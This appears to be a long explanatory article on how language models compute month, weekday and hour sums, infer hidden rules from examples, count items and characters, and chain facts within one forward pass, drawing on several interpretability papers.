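The offset reaches the last position first, at layer 15. When the researchers copied the entire last-position state at that layer from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", the model answered "Saturday", two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. The starting value arrives within the next few layers. After layer 18's MLP has run, swapping the starting month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer begins to work. This MLP therefore seems to compute the result from both inputs. Ordinary addition follows the same timing, although its two operands are harder to separate.

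Haim and McNamee found a similar switch in Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They shifted states by the average difference between the states for two months. This worked best at the input month in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and at the final position in the last third, which puts the switch near layer 21 of Llama's 32. But they defined the switch as the point where shifts at the two positions have equally strong effects, so the sum may first appear earlier.

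If layer 18 performed a rotation, its output should lie on the circle of months. Before layers 22 to 25, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find such a circle for the answer at the last position. This suggests that layer 18 doesn't perform a rotation, but they searched only the five directions along which the states vary most, and other variation could have hidden a circle there. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the circle for the answer to weekday questions only after subtracting everything that the starting day and the offset explained separately.

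### Swapping results between months and sums

A more decisive test uses questions with the same answer but different sums. Three months after June and ten months after November are both September. Ordinary addition gives 6 + 3 = 9 and 11 + 10 = 21, but addition modulo 12 gives 9 for both, so the model's state would not record the difference between 9 and 21. The model prints "September" either way, so its normal output can't show which method it used, but a prompt like "31 + 25 =" lets it print any number.

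Feucht and colleagues therefore patched results from month questions into addition prompts, replacing only the answer subspaces that DAS had found for the two tasks. Patching in the result for "six months after August" should make the model print 14 if it computed the month by ordinary addition, and 2 if it added modulo 12. At layer 18, the model printed the ordinary sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It printed different numbers for month questions that share an answer, and the patch never made a month's name more likely. At this layer, the state therefore holds a number that the model hasn't yet reduced to the range from 1 to 12.

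Patching the other way tests whether later layers can use such a number. If they can, patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into any month question should change the answer to "February". Across the three calendar tasks, this worked at least 40% of the time, and for months it worked about as often as the unmodified model answers correctly.

Patches from the hours task into the addition task already worked well at layer 16, before the model combines the inputs. Hours appear in the prompt as numbers, so these patches may have carried over the two operands, which the model then added. A successful patch therefore shows only that the two tasks represent numbers in compatible ways. The DAS timing shows that the number is a sum by the end of layer 18.

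The patches also show that many of the model's errors come from converting the sum to a month. To find the month 20 months after October, for example, the model needs to add 10 and 20 and then convert 30 to June. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, patching into addition still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum. Consistent with this, accuracy on month questions fell as the sum grew, from 100% when the sum was at most 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36.

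Answers that are 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, make sense if the model stores the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, because 14 and 114 share the same point on each circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds for calendar questions because those questions never require them. If so, the addition prompt that receives the patch might supply them, since about half of the sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 are above 100. We could test this by checking whether the extra 100 appears mainly in prompts whose original sums are above 100.

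Weekdays fit less neatly. If Monday is 1, three days after Friday should give 5 + 3 = 8, but the patched model tends to print 12. All the weekday sums are about 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In the steering experiments described next, counting from Saturday as 0 worked best. The two numberings partly agree, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, which is at the same point as 0 on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, and suspect this happens because weekdays have no standard numbering.

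### Steering the sum

If month questions use the same circles as addition, directions found only on sums should also control the answers about months. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts like "8 + 5 =" to read the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The probes recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 well. On month questions, the same probes showed circles with these periods, although a year has 12 months.

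They then used the probes to set the sum in layer 18 to a chosen number $n'$. For each period $T$, they replaced the state's position on the circle with

$$\alpha\, r_T \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the state's original distance from the circle's center and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the sum to 6 should give June. On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216°, so with $r_T = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ the new point would be (−0.81, −0.59).

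On average, this moved the answers to the intended months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to use $\alpha = 10$, which puts the point at (−8.1, −5.9), far outside anything the model normally produces. Success also varied by question. The method worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" because the intervention had to be unnaturally strong. Later layers respond to these circles, but they probably also use information about the sum that the probes miss.

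### Finding the 28 neurons

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector $d$ to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each vector lies in the answer subspace $R$ from DAS:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^T d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes only to this subspace. A random vector would score about 0.06, because the subspace for addition has 16 dimensions out of 4,096 and $\sqrt{16/4096} = 0.0625$. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, and 28 of layer 18's roughly 14,000 neurons exceeded it for addition. The same cutoff selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the hours neurons were among the 28, as were all the months and weekdays neurons.

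They then tested the 28 neurons by ablation. In one version they set these neurons' activations to zero, and in another they zeroed all the other neurons in layer 18. They also reversed the signs of the 28 activations, which moves each neuron's output to the opposite side of its circle. The calendar results are for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Signs reversed | Chance |
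|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

Removing thousands of other neurons does far less damage than removing these 28, so the 28 account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. But the model still gets 24% of the sums right without them, far more than it would by guessing, so other neurons or layers must also contribute. The MLPs in the other 31 layers were intact throughout.

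The 28 neurons also matter for other wordings, though not always as much. When the question was about a birthday some months away, accuracy was 51% normally, 52% with only these neurons and 34% without them. When it was about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39% normally, 20% with only these neurons and 23% without them, so the model also needs other neurons in the layer for that wording.

The reuse may save capacity. Goodfire suggests that a network with limited parameters does better in training if related tasks share one mechanism. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) cites related evidence from Lan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that one circuit represents both digits and Spanish number words.

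### How the neurons combine two inputs

Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron reads the state twice and multiplies the results. For a state $h$, a neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\; d$$

to the residual stream. The vectors $g$ and $u$ are its gate and up projections, and $d$ is its down projection, the vector it writes. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

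This multiplication lets the model combine the two inputs directly. In neuron 8887, for example, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the up projection is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as six hours. The product is large only when both conditions hold, and then the sum also leaves a remainder of 1, as with 15 + 6 = 21. Feucht and colleagues call this a split pattern because the gate depends on one input and the up projection on the other. For calculations with hours, they found it in 17 of the 28 neurons. In the other 11, both projections depend on both inputs, as they do in all 28 for ordinary addition.

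Trigonometric addition needs products of the two numbers' coordinates, and split neurons could supply them. But neuron 8887 also looks like one entry in a table of remainders. The experiments don't distinguish between these descriptions, and both could be partly right.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and the neuron writes to the circle with that period. A neuron keeps the same pattern across tasks. Neuron 8409, which has a period of 10, responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seventeen hours after 16:00 and seven months after June. June has the same effect on this neuron as a written 6, although the prompt doesn't contain that number.

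A short period helps the model distinguish the right month from its neighbors, as the two neurons with period 2 show. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the state in opposite directions. When the researchers removed only these two neurons, the model's probabilities spread from the right month to its neighbors, which have the wrong parity.

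### Adding 18 and 4

To find the time four hours after 18:00, Llama uses each circle to compute part of 18 + 4 = 22. On each circle, the angles for 18 and 4 add up to the angle for 22.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Remainder of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2 |

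Neurons that write in different directions can combine to produce the right angle. On the period-5 circle, the answer lies at 144°, at the point (−0.81, 0.59). If one neuron writes toward 180° with an activation of 0.81 and another writes toward 90° with an activation of 0.59, their sum points to 144°. Llama has six period-5 neurons that write in various directions, and Feucht and colleagues found that their combined output for this prompt points roughly to the correct angle. The neurons with periods of 2, 10 and 20 also combine to point in the right direction.

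These four circles still don't identify 22, because 2, 42 and 62 have the same four remainders. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive for this prompt, so the model must get the approximate size of the sum from somewhere else. A rough estimate is enough, since 22 is the only number between 13 and 31 with those remainders. Some of this information may come from layer 18 neurons that the cutoff missed. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons in that layer, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition occurred when both numbers were large, and they suspect that they missed neurons with long periods.

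### From 14 to February

By the last layers, the model again represents the answer on a calendar circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a closed curve through the average states for each answer at layer 28 of the same model, then moved the state along it. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer became Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved the state in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. The circle of weekdays or months therefore affects the output, but only after the model has finished the addition. The same may be true of the answer circle that Engels and colleagues saw at layer 25 in Mistral.

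Feucht and colleagues did not analyze how the model gets from 14 in layer 18 to February some layers later, so this step remains unknown. The model could subtract 12, or it could have memorized that 13 goes with January and 14 with February. Its poor results on explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" are some evidence against a general procedure for computing remainders. Memorized pairs would also fit the low accuracy for sums above 24, if such sums are rare in the training text.

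The experiments also covered only one model and only questions that count forward. They did not include questions that require subtraction, such as "What month is four months before July?", or questions that ask for the offset itself, such as "How many months are there from July to September?" It is not known whether the model uses the same 28 neurons for these questions, or whether other models have a similar group.

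## Numbers inferred from examples or counted

In the calculations so far, each operand came from a particular word or number in the prompt. But no single word or number gives an unstated rule, such as "add 7" in "3 → 10, 5 → 12", or the length of a list. The model has to combine information from several positions to get these values.

### The extra 1 in 1 + 1 = 3

In off-by-one addition, the examples read "1+1=3, 2+2=5", so the answer to 3+3 should be 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave such prompts to six models. All six learned the rule to some extent and did better with more examples. The right answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

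To find where the extra 1 comes from in Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues used path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets a change spread through the rest of the network, but path patching lets it reach only a chosen target, such as the output logits or the input to one attention head. They copied a head's output from a run with correct sums into the off-by-one run, and measured how far the answer moved from 7 back to 6:

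$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{correct}}}$$

$F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. Suppose $F$ is −2 in the off-by-one run and 4 in the correct run. A patch that raises it from −2 to −0.38 gives 1.62/(−6) = −27%, the reported value for one head in layer 39. A value of −100% would mean that the patch had fully restored ordinary addition.

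They worked backwards from the output and found three groups of heads, which seem to work in this order:

1. At each example's answer, such as the "3" in "1+1=3", some heads attend to the "=" just before it. The model should already have predicted 2 there, so these heads can bring the prediction to the position of the actual answer.
2. At the final "=", six heads attend to the examples' answers and write the +1. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads, because they resemble induction heads but pass on a rule instead of a token.
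3. Heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with other information.

The evidence is strongest for the second group. With 16 examples, the model answered 86% of the problems correctly. Replacing the six heads' outputs with those from the run with correct sums reduced accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The model can still produce the ordinary sum without these six heads' usual outputs, which suggests that it first computes 6 and then corrects it to 7.

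The heads add 1 only in combination. Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs, along with those of three weaker heads also found to contribute, to the model's run on "2=2, 3=", a prompt without any addition. One head raised the logit of the next number up, another lowered the logit of the input itself, and a third favored every larger digit. Only the sum of all the outputs reliably changed the answer from 3 to 4.

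Ablating the six heads also lowered accuracy when the examples were off by two, when the answers to multiple-choice questions were shifted by one letter, and in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed distance. The model still got some answers right on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks.

They are also involved in base-8 addition, where Gemma learns the wrong rule. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50, while ordinary addition gives 48, so both digits of the ordinary answer have to change. Gemma changed both digits in 16 of 100 such problems and gave the ordinary answer in 68. It also changed a digit in 7 of 100 problems where the ordinary answer was already right. The model seems to have learned to adjust some sums without learning which ones need it.

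Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete, and they did not study what the MLPs contribute. Their experiments don't isolate the step that compares 2 with 3, so the first group's role is partly a guess based on its attention patterns.

### Prompts that hide k

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how a model represents the unstated number. In the paper's prompts, such as "5 → 8, 1 → 4, 2 →", each answer is the input plus an unstated number $k$ between 1 and 30. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 87% right when given five examples.

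They first averaged each attention head's output at the last position over many prompts with the same $k$. If some combination of these averages carries $k$, adding it to the state of a bare prompt such as "2 →" should make the model answer 2 + $k$ without any examples. They searched for a weight $c_h$ between 0 and 1 for each of the 1,024 heads, to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on } x+k\big] + \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

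where the second term pushes unneeded weights to zero. This left 33 heads. Most of them worked just as well when their outputs were averaged over all values of $k$, so they probably carry only general information, such as that the answer is a number. Three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, were enough to get 79% of the bare prompts right. When Hu and colleagues removed the information about $k$ from these three heads in ordinary five-example prompts, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The three heads matter a great deal, but the model must also get $k$ by other routes.

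For each head, six directions account for 97% of the variation between the 30 values of $k$. Along suitable directions, the head's output rises and falls as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50. The short periods give the last digit of $k$ and the long ones its rough size. When Hu and colleagues kept only the short-period directions of the strongest head, the model's answer was often wrong but usually had the correct last digit.

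The inferred $k$ therefore has much the same form as a number written in the prompt, and it reaches the last position at about the same depth, since the heads that fetch written operands in Llama-3-8B are in layers 15 and 16. The model seems to treat $k$ as a normal operand, whereas in off-by-one addition it adds much of the +1 late, as a correction to a sum.

### How the examples combine

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so Hu and colleagues could split it into contributions from each token. The largest came from the examples' answers. The researchers then mixed examples with different rules, such as 5 → 8 and 1 → 6. The "8" contributed the pattern for 3, and the "6" contributed the pattern for 5. The model must therefore work out each difference at the answer's position, before the three heads collect them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports a similar pattern for other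 simple tasks, where the signals from each example roughly add up and clear examples get more weight than ambiguous ones. For instance, "2 → 4" is ambiguous because it fits both "add 2" and "double".

Hu and colleagues also report a form of self-correction. They measured how strongly each of the five examples signaled the right $k$, and correlated these strengths across prompts. For the strongest head, the correlations between the ten pairs of examples added up to −1.74 on average. We can judge the size of this from the variance of the total signal. If each example's strength has a variance of 1, then

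$$\text{Var}(\text{total}) = 5 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between examples $i$ and $j$. Independent examples would give a variance of 5, and here it is 5 − 3.48 = 1.52, so the total fluctuates only about 55% as much. When one example gives a weak signal, others tend to make up for it. Hu and colleagues suggest that later examples correct errors from earlier ones, but the correlations don't show which example responds to which.

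The results are weaker in Qwen2.5-7B. The three best heads produced the right answer on only 29% of the bare prompts, compared with 91% when the model was given examples. Only one of the three used waves. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen processes numbers digit by digit.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, offer a more general account. They model a task as a list of $d$ weights $w$ that turns an input $x$ into an answer $y = w \cdot x$. If all the tasks in a family have the form $w = U\beta$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns, then

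$$y = \beta \cdot (U^T x)$$

and a learner only has to infer the $r$ numbers in $\beta$ from the examples. Under some further assumptions, the main part of its error depends on $r$ instead of the much larger $d$. If a transformer learns this way, a few directions in its state should carry most of the information about the task.

Researchers gave Llama-3-8B examples of factual relations and then corrupted the examples. Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions of the model's hidden state to their values from the run with intact examples recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Inserting another relation's values made the model answer according to that relation.

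This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that a small subspace carries the rule, but the tasks involved no arithmetic. The number of dimensions also depends on how the model encodes numbers, not only on the task. An add-$k$ rule has one unknown number, but each head uses six directions for it because the model encodes numbers as waves.

### Counting the characters in a line

Attention combines examples of a rule well because it averages them, and the average of five examples of "add 3" is still "add 3". But averaging loses the number of items, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over identical items produces the same output for 5 items as for 50.

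The head can avoid this problem by also attending to a marker at the start of the list. If the marker gets as much attention as each of the $n$ items, its share is $1/(n+1)$. But this share makes nearby counts harder to distinguish as the list grows. It drops from 0.200 to 0.167 between 4 and 5 items, and only from 0.0200 to 0.0196 between 49 and 50.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a more elaborate version of this method to keep track of line length. When a text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break wherever the next word won't fit. One of the paper's prompts has lines of up to 50 characters, and its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and period, so the model should start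 a new line. It has to infer both the 42 and the 50, because tokens aren't labeled with their lengths.

The character count begins in the first layer, where several heads use the last line break as a marker. Each head attends only to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then starts to attend to recent tokens instead. Its output is a rough estimate of the number of tokens so far times the average token length of about four characters, corrected if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different points, so their sum covers the whole line. The count estimated from five of these heads has an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using 11 heads in the first two layers raises it to 0.97.

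The model stores the character count as a position on a twisting curve in six dimensions. The count is a good estimate, and probes that read it from the curve are typically off by about five characters. The curve helps the model compare the count with the line width, which it does through an attention score. If both numbers lay along a single direction, the score would depend on their product, which keeps growing instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. With a curve, an attention head can rotate one number's position so that it lines up with a slightly larger value of the other. The head then attends strongly to the earlier line break only when the current line is almost full.

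One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write.

Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues changed the count's position on the curve, the model's prediction of a line break changed too. They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in listings of code changes, without changing the line's length. The counting heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next one.

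### Counting the items in a list

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied how models count the items in lists such as "apple, apple, apple", mainly using Qwen2.5 7B. To read the count at a given position, they copied the model's internal state there into a short prompt containing one placeholder item and the question of how many items there are. If the model answers "3", the copied state encoded a count of 3.

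Each item's state encoded the number of items so far. With identical items, the model gave the right number with a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. When the items differed, the probability fell to 0.57 for the fifth item and 0.12 for the ninth. The commas were more reliable, as each one from the second on encoded the number of the next item, with a probability of at least 0.90 even in mixed lists. Replacing the state of every comma with that of the first severely disrupted the model's answers, so the model relies heavily on the commas.

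The model updates this count from the most recent value instead of recounting the list. Hasani and colleagues copied the states of a list's last few items over the first few items of another list. Suppose the first list has six items, the second has five, and they copy two. The model then counts the next item as 7 and reaches a total of 6 + 5 − 2 = 9. This worked well when the question came before the list (a score of 0.90 out of 1 for two copied items), but poorly when it came after (0.16). The model may keep a much less dependable count when nothing before the list indicates that it will need one.

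Dai and Fan (2026) tested six open models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* and found further evidence that the count is stored along the list. In three of the models, replacing the states of the last eight to twelve items with those from another list often made the model continue from that list's count. The resulting total exactly matched the prediction in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, but in fewer than half for the other two models.

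They also tested which positions the model reads the count from. A linear probe could decode the count at the last position of the prompt, but changing the value along the probe's direction there had essentially no effect on the answer. Shifting the count at all the item positions, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. In those three models, later layers seem to collect the count from across the list.

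### Why accuracy falls

Dai and Fan also asked 205 models to count identical items in strings of increasing length. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Letting models reason before answering did not change the median. Capacity depends on how the list looks. One model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

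The limit arises partly because large counts are harder to tell apart. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that in two models of about 30 billion parameters, the average states for neighboring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. Larger counts also take more layers. In Qwen, the numbers from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layers 5 and 16. Hasani and colleagues conclude that depth limits how far a model can count. But at this rate a count of 627 would take more than 700 layers, so depth can't limit counting in such a simple way in every model.

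Crowding doesn't explain why models make mistakes on short lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen2.5-32B counted lists of ten common words perfectly but got only 5% of lists of eleven right, often answering 12. Llama 3.1-70B tended to undercount. Every model found lists of random strings easier, even though they had about four times as many tokens per item. When the models were wrong, a linear probe at the position where the answer begins still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases.

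If each word is one token, this probe could succeed by reading the position, since the prompt's length would reveal the count. Dai and Fan's results make it less likely that position fully explains the probe's success. When they mixed the target items with others, they could read the number of targets and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions.

If the count is present but the answer is wrong, the model must lose the count on the way to the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes counting errors to a failure of routing. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, notes that the directions that carry the count are almost perpendicular to the ones that produce digits. This is weak evidence, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular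 anyway. Retraining Qwen3-8B gives stronger evidence. Retraining only its output weights for digits left it unable to count in normal use, but retraining part of its attention raised accuracy from 7% to about 96%.

On short lists, models often keep the exact count but fail to route it to the output. On long lists, the count itself also becomes inexact. Once a list exceeded a model's capacity, Dai and Fan could no longer read the exact count at any of the layers they tested. In five of the six open models, the early-layer reading still rose with the true count, but only 30% to 50% as fast as before. In the last layer, the reading fell as the count rose.

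### Rules and counts compared

Another example gives the model another estimate of the same $k$, while another item to count changes the value it has to keep.

| | Hidden $k$ | Characters in a line | Items in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds up | One estimate of $k$ per example | Token lengths | One step per item |
| Where | At the examples' answers | Along the line, from the last break | At items and separators |
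| Code | Waves with periods of 2 to 50 | A curve in six dimensions | Not yet clear |

Hasani and colleagues subtracted the model's average state for the third item in a list from its average state for the sixth, then added the difference to the state for a third item. The model then tended to treat that item as the sixth. This suggests that steps between list counts behave roughly like vectors that can be added to a state to change its count.

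Dai and Fan's study of Gemini 3.7 Flash suggests that the code may also contain circles. When the task exceeded the model's capacity, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was always right. Circles with periods of up to 100 would produce this kind of error, and may also be why some of Llama's month sums came out 100 too high. But Gemini reasons in text before it answers, so it could also have dropped the 100 during that reasoning.

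## Chaining several hidden steps in one pass

When asked what month is six months after August, Llama first computes 14 and then has to convert it to February. In Gao's harder question, the model has to add the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and then, similarly, use the sum, 82, to look up the element lead.

In the uranium question, the two lookups are parallel, so they can use the same layers at different positions. When lookups are serial, each one needs the result of the one before it, so it has to use later layers.

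### Depth as a limit

A forward pass goes through each layer once. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, handled the cube question on the same schedule it seems to use for simpler questions. It would have the 76 by about layer 5, attention would carry it to the end of the prompt around layers 15 and 16, and the sum would appear in layer 18. That would leave 13 layers to get from 82 to the element lead.

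Thirteen layers may be plenty, but they also have to contain the right fact. Models seem to add facts to a name mostly in the early layers. If only the MLPs before layer 10 can map 82 to lead, the model can't use them on an 82 that first appears in layer 18. It would need a second copy of the fact in its later layers.

A longer prompt doesn't remove this limit. Attention in each layer reads states that the previous layer produced, so a chain of dependent steps can't pass through more layers than the model has. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quantifies the limit, based on a 2026 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It measures the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written reasoning token. A chain of thought makes the cube question easy because writing "82" ends such a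 path, and the next forward pass starts at the first layer with 82 in its input.

### Sums of facts and chains of facts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared parallel and serial recall in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got their perfect scores on the uranium question without filler tokens or repeats of the question. On the cube question, Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 tries. Gemini was right 20% of the time without filler tokens and 80% of the time with them.

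Greenblatt then generated many questions of both forms, along with a separate set of longer chains. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall 43 and then the winner for 1943. A three-hop version might ask on what day of the month that winner was born. The set has several safeguards against guessing and shortcuts:

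- Each kind of question has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The same applies to the intermediate values.
- The facts in a chain are mostly unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the link between its two ends.
- Greenblatt left out steps that a familiar phrase almost answers by itself. "17th US president", for example, is nearly another name for Andrew Johnson.

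Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing. Missing facts therefore explain few of its failures.

| Question | Model | No filler or repeats | With filler or repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | Opus 4.5 | 64.7% | 85.7% (repeats) |
| Sum of two facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.7% | 89.0% (filler) |
| Element with that sum as its number | Opus 4.5 | – | 7.3% (repeats) |
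| Element with that sum as its number | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 36.0% (filler) |
| Two hops | Opus 4 | 17% | 31% (filler) |
| Two hops | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% (filler) |
| Three hops | Opus 4 | 5% | 7% (filler) |
| Three hops | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% (filler) |

(The 64.7% is for prompts without example questions. With repeats but still no examples, Opus 4.5 got 84.7%.)

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones.

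The element questions show how much one more serial step lowers accuracy. They use the same kinds of sums, except that atomic numbers can't be inputs, and then ask for the element whose atomic number equals the total. Opus 4.5 gets 85.7% of the sums right on their own and names an element from its atomic number 99.7% of the time. If the two steps failed independently, it would answer about 85% of the element questions correctly, but it answers only 7.3%. The model can usually do each step separately, but it usually can't do one after the other in a single pass.

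Greenblatt also tested chains where the prompt gave every fact in tables, such as a list of prize winners by year. With repeats, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The model therefore has enough layers for several dependent lookups when attention can find each entry in the text. The difficulty must lie largely in retrieving facts from the weights at the right time.

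Adding more facts in parallel is also hard, though less so than adding hops. Greenblatt had expected models to get about half of the five-fact sums right, but they did worse. The errors were often small, though. With six facts and filler tokens, Gemini came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, although the median total was 288. Small errors matter more in a chain, because a model that computes 83 instead of 82 will answer "bismuth" instead of "lead".

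The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions make such inflation less likely, since hidden reasoning should have let the model solve many of those too.

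### Where the first answer forms

Most research on how models chain hidden steps uses names instead of numbers. In early 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues examined prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found substantial evidence that models internally recall the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they then use his identity to find his mother. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second.

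Later that year, Eden Biran and colleagues traced where the two hops happen, in a paper called *Hopping Too Late*. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the process runs roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. Researchers call this hidden middle term the bridge entity.
2. Attention carries information about Lennon to the last position.
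3. Later layers look up his spouse there and produce "Yoko Ono".

Back-patching tests whether the last step fails because it starts too late. It copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer on the same prompt, then runs the model from there. This lets the early layers process a state that already contains Lennon. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

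That number is generous, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and one success was enough. It also doesn't mean that models could correct themselves this way, since choosing the right combination requires knowing the answer. But the result supports the idea that a model can have both facts and still fail because the bridge appears after the layers that could use it.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same order. The bridge was readable by layer 5 at the word for the first relation ("performer" in the example above). After layer 5, the final answer became more probable at the word for the second relation. Swap experiments show that a model can also use such a bridge. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features, its answer for the capital of the state containing Dallas changed from Austin to Sacramento.

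Whether a model can chain two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, couldn't chain two of those facts but could sometimes chain one with a real fact. This may be because training on a few sentences teaches a model to output a name but not to use that name as the input to another lookup. Real facts appear in many contexts, so a model may store them in more than one place. This explanation fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that Llama and Qwen can often retrieve a fact through a deeper set of layers.

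Models are slow to learn to chain hidden steps, even with ordinary training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on questions that ask for a person's birth year without first asking who the person is. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, and most of the others stayed close to random guessing. With 500 tokens of background text, even the largest models lost most of their advantage.

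### Numbers as the middle step

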